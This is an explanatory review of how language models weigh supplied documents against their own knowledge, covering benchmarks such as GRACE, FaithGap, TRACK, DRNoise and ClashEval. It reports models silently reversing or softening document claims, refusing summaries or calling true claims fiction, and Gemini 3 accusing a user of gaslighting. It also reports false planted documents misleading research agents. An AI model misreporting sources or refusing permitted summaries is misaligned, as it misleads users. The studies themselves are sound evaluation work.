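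Graders can also confuse the standards. In one of Sun and colleagues' examples, a passage recommends treating toothache with honey and vinegar, sandpaper and motor oil. A model repeated this advice faithfully, but GPT-4o, the grader, marked the answer wrong because the advice was dangerous. On 50 examples, GPT-4o's agreement with human graders was 0.79 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, compared with 0.90 between the humans. The grader's instructions should specify whether an answer that faithfully repeats a false passage counts as correct.

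### When a disagreement favours the document

When the standard is truth, the right response to a disagreement depends on how reliable each source is. Suppose documents are right 90% of the time, a model's prior is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. The two can disagree in three ways:

| | Calculation | Probability | Share of disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the document is right | 0.9 × 0.2 | 0.18 | 64% |
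| Only the prior is right | 0.1 × 0.8 | 0.08 | 29% |
| Both are wrong | 0.1 × 0.2 | 0.02 | 7% |

The model should change its answer here. But if documents are right only half the time, the three probabilities become 0.10, 0.40 and 0.10, and the model's prior answer is more likely to be correct than the document's, by 67% to 17%. The two cases can have the same model, question and document wording, and differ only in the reliability of the collection the document came from.

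The calculation rests on several assumptions:

- Each question has one correct answer.
- Two wrong answers always differ. If the question is yes/no, two wrong answers always match instead, so the last row isn't a disagreement and the document is favoured 69% to 31%.
- The errors are independent. In practice, a false claim on a popular web page may also be in the training data, and obscure questions are hard for both sources.
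- The 80% applies to the question at hand.

When the document and the prior disagree, the more accurate source is on average more likely to be right, even if their errors are correlated. This is because the share of cases in which only the document is right, minus the share in which only the prior is right, always equals the difference in their accuracy (here, 0.18 − 0.08 = 0.90 − 0.80). Correlated errors can still change how strongly a disagreement favours the more accurate source.

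The last assumption matters more, because a model that is right 80% of the time overall may be right 97% of the time when it gives the same answer in every sample. If a 90% reliable document contradicts one of those consistent answers, the model's answer has a 76% chance of being right and the document's has a 21% chance. The same document should therefore change the model's answer when its samples vary but not when they all agree, provided that agreement is a reliable sign of accuracy. *BaRe-Mem* (2026) derives a similar rule for a model that can consult outside advisers. The better the model is on its own, the more reliable the best adviser must be before consulting is worthwhile.

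### GRACE: one question with four contexts

To test this experimentally, an evaluator has to vary whether the document is right without changing the question or what the model knows. Pham Van and Tran built a benchmark called GRACE to do this. Its documents are small sets of facts from Wikidata, such as who received which award. One question asks what award John Steinbeck received. GRACE gives each question four contexts:

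| Context | What it contains | In the Steinbeck example |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | The original facts | The Nobel Prize in Literature |
| Broken | The same facts with a necessary one removed | No award |
| Wrong branch | A false fact in place of the true one | The Alabama Hall of Fame |
| Competing | The true fact and the false one | Both awards |

The gold answer is the true one in all four conditions. The model's answer without context also stays the same, so only the context can cause a difference between conditions.

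Each correct answer scores 1, each wrong answer −1 and each abstention 0. The total is divided by the number of questions and multiplied by 100. A system that gets 60 of 100 questions right, gets 30 wrong and abstains on 10 scores 30. An answer with probability q of being right has an expected score of q − (1 − q), or 2q − 1, before multiplying by 100. The model should therefore answer when q is above one half and otherwise abstain. Abstaining can be the best response when the document and the prior conflict. For example, if both are right 80% of the time, each is right in only 44% of their disagreements, so the model should abstain.

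### Why a fixed rule scores along a straight line

Suppose the prior is right 80% of the time, as before, and the share of right documents varies. Three simple rules then have these expected scores:

| Share of documents that are right | Always follow the document | Always follow the prior | Answer only when they agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 60 | 40 |
| 80% | 60 | 60 | 64 |
| 90% | 80 | 60 | 72 |

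Each column is a straight line. For every ten-point increase in the share of right documents, the score rises by 20 for following the document, by 0 for following the prior and by 8 for answering only when they agree. Pham Van and Tran show that this holds for any fixed rule. If π is the share of right documents, then

Score = π × (score with right documents) + (1 − π) × (score with wrong documents)

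A rule counts as fixed if it doesn't use π, even if it examines every question and document closely.

Someone who knows π, the share of documents that are right, can switch rules as it changes. In the example, following the prior is best until π reaches 75%, answering only on agreement is best from 75% to 83%, and following the document is best above that. As π rises, the best attainable score is flat at first, then rises by 8 points for every ten-point increase in π, then by 20. This curve is convex, as is the maximum of any set of straight lines, and it gets steeper wherever the highest line changes. A fixed rule can match the best score at some values of π but falls below it wherever another rule is better.

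The proof assumes that only π changes. If a new collection has more wrong documents and also harder questions, the scores with right and wrong documents will change too, and the formula will no longer predict the result.

Pham Van and Tran tested thirteen methods on 675 questions, using Qwen3.5-35B-A3B and Llama 3.1 8B. No method did well on both clean and wrong contexts. With Qwen, a plain prompt that lets the model weigh the context against its own knowledge scored 70.5 on clean contexts and −63.9 on wrong ones. Astute RAG, which first has the model write down what it remembers, scored 40.1 and −8.4. By the formula, the plain prompt scores higher only when more than 65% of contexts are right, so the ranking of the two methods depends on a benchmark's mix of right and wrong documents.

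### Amplifying the document

Some methods try to handle conflicts by giving the document more weight. Context-aware decoding (CAD), which Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, introduced, runs the model with and without the document at every token. It then boosts the tokens that the document made more likely:

Adjusted probability ∝ p(with) × [p(with) / p(without)]^α

The weight α sets the strength of the boost, and 0 means ordinary decoding. In Shi and colleagues' example, a document says that Argentina won the World Cup in 1978, 1986 and 2022, but LLaMA still answers that it has won two. Suppose the document lowers the probability of "Two" from 0.9 to 0.55 and raises that of "Three" from 0.1 to 0.45. With α at 1, the two answers get 0.55²/0.9 and 0.45²/0.1, which scale to 0.14 and 0.86. The model now answers "Three", and it would make the same switch if the document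 were false.

Shi and colleagues tested CAD on passages with swapped names and counted the substituted name as correct. LLaMA 30B's accuracy rose from 9.6% to 37.7%. CAD made the model much more faithful to the passages, but it may also have made its answers less true.

A fixed weight can also do harm when there is no conflict. Wang, Prasad and colleagues (2024), in *AdaCAD*, therefore set α at each token to the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the model's probabilities with and without the document. This is a relative of the persuasion score. It averages the two sets of probabilities, measures how far each one is from that average, and takes the mean of the two distances. Llama 3 8B had the following accuracy:

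| | Ordinary decoding | CAD | AdaCAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped names | 47.8% | 77.9% | 62.3% |
| TriviaQA (general trivia) | 85.7% | 40.2% | 82.5% |
| Average of six datasets | 60.4% | 49.1% | 62.5% |

AdaCAD gained less than CAD on conflicts but avoided most of the damage CAD did elsewhere. However, the tests used gold passages, passages retrieved from Wikipedia, tables needed to answer the question, or altered passages whose false answer counted as correct. Following them was nearly always right by the answer key, so these tests can't show what happens when documents are wrong. Even a small weight can do harm. *No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding* (2026) notes that when a document adds nothing useful, a slight boost can still change one token and, as a result, the rest of the answer.

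### A divergence shows a conflict, not who is right

AdaCAD gives a document more weight when it disagrees more with the prior, as measured by the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the model's probabilities with and without the document. Like the persuasion score, this divergence can be the same for a right document and a wrong one, because swapping the two sets of probabilities doesn't change it. If the only candidates are Leo XIV and Francis, it is 0.37 nats both when an outdated page lowers the probability of Leo XIV from 0.9 to 0.1 and when a current report raises it from 0.1 to 0.9. AdaCAD would give both documents the same weight, although only the current report is right.

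Pham Van and Tran prove this. In a conflict, the odds that the document rather than the prior is right equal the odds before seeing any evidence, multiplied by how much more likely the evidence is if the document is right than if the prior is. If the divergence has the same distribution whichever is right, it multiplies the odds by 1, so no rule that uses the divergence can beat the best rule that ignores it.

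Even a symmetric divergence could carry some information about whether the context is right, since wrong contexts might cause larger divergences than right ones. With Llama, the divergence at the first token averaged 0.335 for wrong contexts and 0.284 for clean ones, which makes it a weak detector of wrong contexts. But AdaCAD gives the context more weight when the divergence is high. Among wrong contexts, the divergence was 0.345 when the model knew the answer and 0.343 when its own answer was wrong, so it didn't help identify when the prior was reliable. A more direct test would compare conflicts in which only the context is right with conflicts in which only the prior is right.

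On GRACE, the methods had these scores with Llama 3.1 8B:

| Method | Clean | Broken | Wrong branch | Competing | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 55.7 | 31.7 | −19.1 | 41.8 | 27.5 |
| CAD | 60.3 | 35.6 | −45.5 | 14.7 | 16.3 |
| AdaCAD | 66.8 | 37.3 | −61.5 | 17.3 | 15.0 |
| Pham Van and Tran's method | 57.6 | 37.6 | −4.1 | 48.9 | 35.0 |

AdaCAD had the highest score of any method on clean contexts and one of the lowest on wrong ones. When given wrong contexts for 267 questions it could answer correctly without a context, the model answered wrongly 20% of the time with the plain prompt, 48% with CAD and 70% with AdaCAD. It was right only 11% to 13% of the time with all three. The rest were abstentions, and Pham Van and Tran conclude that amplifying the context turned abstentions into wrong answers.

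AdaCAD scored badly here, but amplification may not be the only reason. The plain prompt included instructions that neither source was automatically right and that the model could reply "INSUFFICIENT", while CAD and AdaCAD ran with a different prompt. CAD's weight was fixed at 1 and AdaCAD's can't exceed 0.69, so if amplification alone caused the errors, CAD should have made more of them than AdaCAD, but it made fewer. Running AdaCAD's prompt with α at 0 would show how much of the difference comes from the prompt.

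Some evidence suggests that the divergence itself plays a role. When Pham Van and Tran sorted the wrong contexts into thirds by divergence, AdaCAD's score fell from −38 in the lowest third to −79 in the highest, while the plain prompt's score showed no clear trend. But the pattern disappeared when they averaged the divergence over all the tokens in the answer instead of using only the first token's.

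### Estimating both sources

Pham Van and Tran's own method estimates how reliable the model's knowledge is and lets the user state how reliable the documents are. It has four steps:

1. The model writes short notes of what it knows about the question and the supplied facts, without answering. It does this six times, because it tends to repeat what it knows and vary what it guesses.
2. A small trained network estimates the probability that each note is true and rewords it accordingly, from "I am confident" to "I am not sure, but possibly".
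3. The model reads the question, the unedited context and the notes. It reports what the context says, what it knows itself and what it concludes.
4. A trained selector estimates the probability that each candidate answer is right, adjusts it for the share of right documents, and gives the best answer if its probability is above one half.

The adjustment multiplies the odds of any answer that came from the context. A quarter of the contexts in the selector's training data were clean, which is odds of 1 to 3. If a user states that half of the documents are right, the odds are 1 to 1, so the selector triples the odds of the context's answer. A probability of 0.40 becomes 0.67, and the system answers instead of abstaining. The adjustment is incomplete because it doesn't lower the probability of a competing answer from memory. Pham Van and Tran acknowledge this and say the adjustment errs towards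 keeping the model's own knowledge.

With Qwen, the method scored 45.3 across the four contexts, compared with 29.4 for the best alternative. Most of the improvement came from wrong contexts, where it scored 17.9 and the plain prompt scored −63.9. Without the notes, the total fell by 21.7 points. The method takes 5.2 seconds per question instead of 0.07.

They also mixed clean and wrong contexts in different proportions and told the system the true share each time. This is information that the other methods didn't get, but Pham Van and Tran compensated by comparing the system with whichever alternative turned out best at that share. The lead was:

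| Share of right contexts | Lead with Qwen | Lead with Llama |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 25.7 | 10.7 |
| 25% | 25.8 | 11.7 |
| 50% | 21.3 | 4.4 |
| 75% | 11.4 | 4.1 |
| 99% | 1.5 | 0.7 |

The last row and Llama's lead at 75% are within the margin of error. The lead should disappear as the share approaches 100%, because following the document is then already the best rule.

All these figures come from questions used to develop the method, so they are probably optimistic. A trained selector could also exploit a flaw in the benchmark, which uses "George Washington" as the false answer in 101 of the 675 wrong contexts. Removing those contexts and the matching competing ones barely changed the overall score (46.1 with Qwen), so the flaw doesn't explain the gain.

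With Qwen, the method did not beat the plain prompt on two other datasets. On yes/no questions about housing law, Qwen's own answers were wrong 60% of the time, so its notes were of little use, and the method scored 2.0 against the plain prompt's 11.4. Telling the system that 99% of the documents were right raised its score to 8.8. On GRACE-QT, a set of other question types with unaltered facts, where prior knowledge was little help, the method scored 2.7 and the plain prompt 4.0, a difference within the margin of error.

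On ClashEval, a test made up mostly of altered passages, the method with Llama beat CAD by 16 points and AdaCAD by 21. But it scored −29.1, while a method that ignored the passages and often abstained scored −9.5. The selector had learned from lists of facts and was badly overconfident about prose. It gave its answers an average probability of 0.49, but only 18% were right. The method therefore needs probabilities that are accurate for the kind of document in use, as well as the share of documents that are right. Getting accurate probabilities may require labelled examples from the same setting.

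### Reporting skill with the share of right documents

Skill over the prior has the same dependence on the documents. If the questions stay the same, the score without documents doesn't change, so the skill also follows a straight line between its value with right documents and its value with wrong ones. Without any context, Qwen answered 43.4% of the GRACE questions correctly and 44.6% wrongly, a score of −1.2. With a perfect score of 100, the plain prompt's skill on clean contexts is (70.5 + 1.2) / (100 + 1.2), or 0.71. The same calculation for other mixtures gives:

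| Share of right contexts | Plain prompt | Pham Van and Tran's method, default setting |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| 90% | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| 50% | 0.04 | 0.42 |
| 10% | −0.49 | 0.23 |
| 0% | −0.62 | 0.19 |

For the same model, prompt and questions, one evaluator could report that documents removed 71% of the plain prompt's possible shortfall, and another that they made its answers much worse. The ranking also changes, because the plain prompt is ahead only if more than 93% of contexts are right.

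A skill score for documents should therefore always come with the share of right documents in the test. Reporting skill separately for right and wrong documents is better still, because readers can then calculate the score for their own collection. A company whose search system returns a right passage 70% of the time can weight the two values by 0.7 and 0.3, which gives 0.31 for the plain prompt.

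Real searches also return many passages that don't address the question, and the evaluator needs to count and score these separately. People can check a random sample of retrieved passages against the gold answers to estimate what share is right, wrong or irrelevant. Outside a controlled test, right and wrong documents usually accompany different questions, so the scores without documents will also differ between the groups. In that case, the evaluator should weight each group's mean scores with and without documents by the group's share, then calculate the skill from the totals.

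## Testing for models that ignore documents

A model that ignores documents gives the same answers with and without them. The clearest sign is near-zero skill over the prior on questions where the prior was wrong and the input contained the gold evidence. On other questions, skill could be near zero because the prior was already right or because the documents lacked the evidence.

Suppose a model has a firm wrong prior on 100 questions. Given the gold evidence, it answers 20 correctly, repeats its wrong prior on 50, gives a new wrong answer on 20 and declines to answer 10. Only the 50 repeated answers look like cases where the model ignored the evidence, but an accuracy of 20% doesn't distinguish them from the other 30 questions it didn't answer correctly. The model may have used the evidence even in some of those 50 cases. If the probability of the prior answer fell from 0.95 to 0.60, the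 model used the evidence but not enough to change its answer.

### Other explanations to rule out

Before concluding that a model ignored a document, an evaluator should rule out simpler causes:

| Other explanation | How to check |
|---|---|
| The evidence never reached the model | Count the tokens it processed, and ask it to copy out the decisive sentence |
| The model didn't find the evidence among other text | Supply the gold evidence alone |
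| The passage doesn't contain the answer | Have a person answer from the passage |
| The gold answer is out of date | Compare it with a current source |
| The model misread the question | Reword it and add any missing date or name |
| The model used the fact but made a later mistake | Ask for the fact on its own |
| The answer is right but in an unexpected format | Read a sample of the answers marked wrong |
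| The model declined to answer | Count refusals separately and ask for a best guess |

A low recovered fraction can't distinguish the first two from neglect, because in all three cases the model does worse with the full documents than with the gold evidence alone.

Test data is often faulty when facts change over time. *Question Answering under Temporal Conflict* (2025) pairs questions with versions of Wikipedia pages saved at different dates, and a manual check showed that some pages didn't contain the answer. One question asks which team LeBron James played for in 2014. He played for Miami until that summer and then joined Cleveland, so an answer that contradicts the page may refer to a different part of the year.

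Old answer keys create the opposite problem by making a correct answer look like a failure to use the document. *When Benchmarks Age* (2025) reports that researchers still rely on question sets that nobody has systematically updated, including Natural Questions and TruthfulQA, whose citations passed 1,000 in 2024 alone. The passages supplied with such questions are often outdated too. A model with newer knowledge can then answer correctly but be marked wrong and appear to have ignored its document.

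### Documents that differ in one claim

In *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested whether models report a claim less faithfully when it conflicts with their priors. They wrote 940 pairs of documents that were identical except for the central claim. In one pair, a large study concludes that infants should sleep on their backs in one document and on their stomachs in the other. The documents averaged 264 words and read like formal institutional reports. Each model had to summarize each document in one sentence.

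Another model, Qwen2.5 32B, judged whether each summary was faithful. On a sample of 100, its verdicts matched the majority of five human annotators every time. The main measure is the FaithGap:

FaithGap = faithful summaries of accepted claims (%) − faithful summaries of rejected claims (%)

The test compares a model's summaries of two versions of a document, one containing the accepted claim and one containing a different claim. If the model summarizes only the first version well, length, style and instructions can't explain the difference, because they are the same for both. The result isn't a skill score, because that would require a baseline without the document, and a model can't summarize a document it hasn't received.

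Zahraei and colleagues tested 22 checkpoints, which are saved versions of models, some of them from different stages of the same model's training. Every checkpoint had a positive gap, from 3.8 to 32.3 percentage points:

| Model | Faithful, accepted claim | Faithful, rejected claim | FaithGap | FaithGap with step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B, early checkpoint without safety data | 94.5% | 90.7% | 3.8 | 12.5 |
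| Llama 3.1 8B | 97.1% | 89.9% | 7.2 | 12.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 95.7% | 69.6% | 26.1 | 40.7 |
| GPT-4o | 99.1% | 78.6% | 20.5 | 21.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.0% | 66.7% | 32.3 | 32.1 |

The gap varied by subject. It averaged 30.7 points for claims about health, science and social groups that could cause harm if people believed them, and 16.8 points for plain facts and mathematics. For contested questions, such as whether the multiverse is proper science, it averaged −0.4 points, as one would expect if models have no firm prior on them.

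The figure for facts and mathematics is the better guide to reliance on priors. A false claim about an integral is harmless, so only a conflict with what the model learned would lead the model to suppress it. With a false claim about infant sleep, the model may be avoiding harm as well as following its prior. Every checkpoint received the same pairs, so the labels "accepted" and "rejected" describe what models generally accept. Asking each checkpoint about each claim without a document would show whether the labels fit that checkpoint.

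### Preference training and step-by-step reasoning

Developers usually turn a base model into a chatbot in stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example responses. In preference training, it learns from pairs of responses, one of them marked as better. The checkpoints in this experiment used a method called direct preference optimization (DPO). The gap grew at this stage in all four models with checkpoints from before and after:

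| Model | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training |
|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B | 6.3 | 26.1 |
| Tulu 3 70B | 4.2 | 31.2 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 5.0 | 11.3 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 12.3 | 24.7 |

Zahraei and colleagues suggest that the training pairs mark faithful summaries of objectionable claims as the worse response. To test the role of safety training, they trained an 8-billion-parameter model with and without the examples a classifier labelled as safety-related. Removing these examples made the model 7.5 points more faithful on potentially harmful claims but slightly less faithful on facts and mathematics. The overall gap after preference training fell only from 21.8 to 20.2 points, so the safety examples explain little of it.

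Changing the preferences had a larger effect. When the researchers reran preference training with faithful summaries of rejected claims marked as the better response, the gap fell from 21.6 to 10.7 points. This is good evidence that the choice of preferred responses affects the gap, though about half of it remained.

Step-by-step reasoning widened the gap in 17 of the 22 checkpoints. Four of the exceptions were versions of Tulu 3 that had been through preference training. (In the CoPE experiments, two reasoning models also drew less on the supplied text than other models did, although the measure couldn't separate memory from new inferences.)

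The other exception was Claude Sonnet 4.6, but its almost unchanged gap is misleading. With step-by-step reasoning, its share of faithful summaries fell from 66.7% to 10.3% for rejected claims and from 99.0% to 42.4% for accepted ones, so the gap between the two rates barely changed. Many of its summaries described the document as fiction, satire or a thought experiment, even when the claim was true. Evaluators should therefore report both rates along with the gap.

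### Refusals, corrections and silent reversals

The FaithGap counts several kinds of response as failures, and not all of them show reliance on the prior. A summary is faithful if it reports the claim at full strength, with or without a clearly separate disclaimer. The failures are:

- silently reversing the claim, as when a document says a study confirmed that 2 + 2 = 5 and the summary says it confirmed that 2 + 2 = 4
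- softening the claim, for example by changing "confirmed" to "suggests"
- labelling the claim with a word such as "falsely"
- reporting the claim and then correcting it in the same summary
- describing the document as fiction or satire
- refusing to write a summary

Only a silent reversal replaces the document's claim with the model's prior. A model that reports a claim and then corrects it has read the document, and readers can see the disagreement. The rule on softening is especially strict because even "according to the document" counts as a failure, although many editors would call that phrase accurate attribution.

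Two models with almost the same gap can behave very differently. After preference training, Tulu 3 70B silently reversed 23.9% of the rejected claims and refused none. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 19.4% of the time. It silently reversed only 1.3% of the potentially harmful claims, and on facts and mathematics it reported the claim and then corrected it 23.4% of the time. About 83% of the summaries Claude wrote were faithful, so excluding refusals would halve its gap to about 16 points.

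Changing the instruction can show whether a model is able to report a claim that it usually alters. Zahraei and colleagues added an instruction to report only what the document states and leave out the model's own knowledge and judgement. Faithful summaries of rejected claims rose from 78.6% to 96.1% for GPT-4o and from 83.2% to 97.0% for DeepSeek-V3, so both models had evidently already been able to read the claims. For Gemma 3 12B, the share fell from 86.7% to 80.1%, largely because the instruction also ruled out the separate disclaimers that had counted as faithful.

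The gap also appeared when 19 open models had to answer a question from the same documents, averaging 30.6 points for the potentially harmful claims and 9.5 for facts and mathematics. Silent reversals may depend more on the documents' formal style. When the researchers gave seven models 328 real Reddit posts containing health misinformation, 37% to 46% of the summaries written with the plain prompt were unfaithful, mostly because they softened the claim. Only 2 of 4,592 responses, including those with step-by-step reasoning, silently reversed it. The posts had no matching versions with accepted claims, so these rates can't show how much of the softening was due to disagreement with the claims.

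### Updated facts in multi-step questions

Many questions require a model to combine several facts, rather than report one claim as in a summary. *Tracking the Limits of Knowledge Propagation* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces TRACK, a test with 1,500 such questions: 500 about facts from Wikidata, 500 programming problems and 500 mathematics problems. One question asks where the spouse of the current UK prime minister was born. A model whose prior is that Rishi Sunak is prime minister has to accept that Keir Starmer is, and then work out where Starmer's spouse was born.

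The test has three steps:

1. Split each question into the facts needed to answer it, usually about four or five.
2. Ask the model about each fact ten times. If the correct answer isn't the most common one, the fact counts as unknown to that model.
3. Ask the full question with and without the unknown facts added after it.

This design finds the model's wrong priors before supplying the evidence, and it supplies only the facts that each model lacks. The table shows accuracy without and with those facts, followed by the skill over the prior calculated from the two figures:

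| Model | Wikidata | Programming | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 11B | 32.6% → 34.0% (0.02) | 29.3% → 27.1% (−0.03) | 40.4% → 40.2% (0.00) |
| Qwen3 8B | 26.8% → 91.6% (0.89) | 39.7% → 40.6% (0.01) | 85.0% → 87.0% (0.13) |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 49.8% → 93.7% (0.87) | 48.0% → 49.2% (0.02) | 94.0% → 98.7% (0.78) |

Llama's result on the Wikidata questions fits the pattern of neglect, since its priors were wrong, the prompt contained the correct facts, and its skill was 0.02. But Qwen3 1.7B, which has less than a sixth as many parameters, improved from 17.1% to 90.9% on the same questions. Such a large difference is a reason to check that the facts reached Llama and that it could copy them out.

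The programming scores are also near zero, but for other reasons. The models already knew more of the necessary facts, so they had less to gain. They also made mistakes after using the facts correctly. When given the missing facts, OpenAI's o4-mini included every required fact in its reasoning on 77.0% of the programming problems, but it also produced a working program on only 40.6%.

Feng and colleagues conclude that supplying updated facts can make performance worse. The evidence for this is weaker than it sounds. When they simply added each question's missing facts, no model's accuracy fell by more than 2.2 percentage points, which is within the margin of error. The largest drops appeared when they also turned on longer thinking and used a stricter score, which requires both a correct answer and reasoning that includes every necessary fact. For Qwen3 4B in mathematics, the strict score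 fell from 63.0% to 36.5%, although accuracy rose from 74.1% to 87.5%. The run without facts didn't use longer thinking, so the comparison can't show whether the facts or the thinking lowered the strict score.

Irrelevant facts had a larger effect. When the prompt contained the missing facts for 500 questions instead of one, Qwen3 1.7B's strict score on the Wikidata questions fell from 83.6% to 22.2%, while GPT-4.1 mini scored 70.8% both times. Qwen3 1.7B's lower score was still far above the 4.5% it scored with no facts. Since it used the facts well when they were the only ones in the prompt, it seems to have failed to find them among the others.

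Final accuracy can also misstate how many facts a model ignored. Depending on the kind of problem, 8% to 15% of the necessary facts were the first to be missing from a model's reasoning, and another 8% to 32% were missing after an earlier failure. A model that neglects one fact can therefore appear to have ignored several. Accuracy can also hide an ignored fact when a model uses an outdated name but gets the right answer by coincidence, perhaps because two leaders' spouses were born in the same place. With the facts supplied, Llama 3.2 11B answered 34.0% of the Wikidata questions correctly, but its reasoning included all the necessary facts in only 13.2% of cases.

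### Do models resist updates to changing facts?

Some facts, such as who leads a country, change repeatedly, so a model's training data may contain several answers from different years. One earlier study, DYNAMICQA, found that documents change models' answers less easily for these facts than for others, while another, MULAN, found the opposite. Dey, Ounis and colleagues (2026) reran both studies in *Temporal Conflicts in LLMs* and found that the result depends strongly on the dataset and somewhat on the model's size.

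DYNAMICQA measures how far a document shifts the model's probabilities, while MULAN counts how often the answer changes. A large shift can leave the most likely answer unchanged. But if a question has two possible answers and a document lowers the probability of the prior answer from 0.55 to 0.45, the answer changes even though the persuasion score is only 0.02 nats. If the training data contains several answers to a question because the correct answer has changed over time, the model's prior may be divided between them. Documents could then change the model's answer often while shifting its probabilities very little. Evaluators should report both measures, grouped by how strongly the model favored its prior answer.

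### Gemini 3 and the year 2025

Gemini 3 disregarded good evidence in November 2025, when it rejected the news articles that Karpathy supplied to prove the date and accused him of trickery and gaslighting. He had access to the model a day before its release on 18 November. Its training data ended in 2024 and it was not connected to the internet, according to Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025*.

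BusinessGhana's *Gemini 3 refused to believe it was 2025 and hilarity ensued*, a reprint of TechCrunch's report, states that Gemini apologized once it could search the web and wrote in one reply, "I am suffering from a massive case of temporal shock right now". Storyboard18 noted that other people then described similar arguments with language models, including some about who held political office.

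A model can fall back on its priors in its reasoning without this showing in its answers. *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* describes how the writer of a nonfiction newsletter about AI used Gemini 3 to edit an article on recent events. The summary of the model's reasoning that Google displays described the article as "a purely fictional scenario with 2025 as the date", then moved on to editing the text for flow and clarity. A test that scored only the edited article could miss that the model had treated it as fiction.

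Both accounts are anecdotes, so neither shows how often the problem occurs. Karpathy's conversation also doesn't show why search worked when his articles hadn't. The search results may have contained better evidence, or Gemini may have been more likely to accept text from its own tool than from a user. An evaluator could test this by supplying the same article once in the user's message and once as a search result.

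### When distrust is reasonable

Gemini had some reason to be suspicious, because people do give models fabricated documents. Feng and colleagues warn that a model trained to accept every updated fact could be easier to mislead with false ones. Once a document supports a surprising claim, the odds that the claim is true equal the prior odds multiplied by how many times more likely such a document is to appear if the claim is true than if it is false.

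Suppose a model assigns a 0.1% probability to a certain president being captured this month. A user then pastes in a news article about the capture, and such an article is 100 times more likely to appear if the capture happened than if it didn't. The probability rises only to about 9%, so the model can reasonably remain doubtful. A second, independent article of the same quality would raise it to 91%.

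Several documents from one user aren't independent, because someone who fakes one article can fake a whole set. Matching reports from separate news organizations are harder to fake. A model can therefore have good reason to accept a claim from search results after doubting it in a user's message.

By contrast, a model should expect the current date to be later than its training data, because companies release models months after the data ends and people keep using them long after that. A model whose data ends in 2024 should consider a later year very likely before it reads any article. If it gives this a probability of 0.95, an article that is equally likely to appear whether or not the year is later would leave the probability at 0.95. Gemini's main error was therefore its prior about the date, which led it to distrust the articles. Developers can avoid this error by putting the current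 date in the instructions that the model receives with every conversation.

A model's distrust of a document also matters less when the user only wants to know what the document says. Zahraei and colleagues distinguish a request to summarize a document from a question such as "should I drink bleach?", where they want the model to intervene. A model that doubts a document can still report accurately what it claims and add a separate warning.

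An evaluator can test whether a model's distrust is useful by giving it a mix of genuine and fabricated reports, written in the same style, about events after its cutoff. If the model rejects 60% of each, its distrust doesn't depend on whether a report is true. If it rejects 10% of the genuine reports and 60% of the fabricated ones, its distrust is somewhat useful, even though it still makes the model miss some correct answers.

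## Testing for models that trust wrong documents

When documents are wrong, a model that trusts them replaces correct answers with wrong ones, so its skill over the prior is negative. Most of the loss comes from questions where the prior was right, because on the other questions a wrong document usually just swaps one wrong answer for another.

Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly without documents, and an evaluator then adds a false document to each question. The model keeps 20 of its 60 correct answers, adopts the document's answer on 35 and gives another answer on 5. Accuracy falls from 60% to 20%, a skill score of −1. The 35 adopted answers are the best evidence of over-trust, since the other 5 may come from confusion. The skill score is undefined for those 60 questions alone because the model's prior accuracy on them is 100%. The evaluator can instead report the share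 of correct prior answers that the model replaced with the document's answer, here 35 of 60, or 58%.

Lucky guesses inflate the share of right answers that false evidence changes, because a guess is easy to change. *MisleadQA* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) gave six open-weight models multiple-choice questions with and without a false sentence. On a sample of 200 questions, adding the sentence changed 71% of the models' right answers on average. Among questions that a model had answered correctly with the options in three different orders, the figure was 55%.

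### Why true documents alone can't reveal it

If every document in a test is true, copying the document is always correct. Suppose one model always repeats the document, while another compares it with its prior and wrongly keeps the prior on 5% of the questions. With true documents, the first scores 100% and the second 95%, so the test favours the model that checks nothing. If a fifth of the documents are false and the second model answers correctly on 70% of those, it scores 90% overall and the first scores 80%. (Pham Van and Tran found the same reversal with AdaCAD, which did best on clean contexts and very badly on wrong ones.)

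*DRNoise* (2026) shows how much a test with only true documents can miss. It gave 100 business questions to research agents, which search a collection of documents over many steps. One question was which supplier held a current safety certificate on 31 March 2024 and delivered all three of its March shipments on time. No single document names the supplier, so the agent must combine several records. In a second run, the researchers added one false document per question, such as a trade review naming the wrong supplier.

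| Model | Accuracy, true documents only | Accuracy, one false document added | Right answers replaced by the false one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.3% | 26.0% | 72.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.7% | 1.0% | 98.1% |
| MiMo v2.5 | 82.0% | 1.0% | 96.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.7% | 15.7% | 80.4% |

With only true documents, DeepSeek V4 Flash looks better than GPT-5.4, and MiMo v2.5 looks just as good.

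These agents had to find the answers in the records, so the false document overrode other documents rather than a prior. The agents seem to have failed partly because they stopped searching too soon. GPT-5.4 averaged 7.1 searches per question without the false document and 4.5 with it. When the researchers put all the records into its input, it answered all 100 questions correctly without the false document and 91 with it.

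People seem to resist a false page much better than models do. In *The Synthetic Web* (2026), a single false article at the top of the search results cut GPT-5's accuracy from 65.1% to 18.2%. The accuracy of people using the same search tool fell from 98% to 93%.

### ClashEval and the models of 2024

A test with only wrong documents has the opposite flaw, because a model can pass it by ignoring every document. Wu, Wu and Zou (2024), in *ClashEval*, therefore compared cases in which only the prior was right with cases in which only the document was right. They wrote nearly 1,300 questions in six domains, each with a real passage that contained the answer, and then altered the answer by different amounts:

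| Domain | Questions | Alterations |
|---|---|---|
| Drug dosages | 249 | Ten, from a tenth of the true figure to ten times it |
| News | 238 | The same ten |
| Olympic records | 191 | The same ten |
| Years | 200 | Ten, up to a century earlier or later |
| Names | 200 | Three, for example Bob Green to Rob Greene, Bilgorn Grevalle or Blob Lawnface |
| Places | 200 | Three, for example Miami to Fort Lauderdale, Marisole or Miameme |

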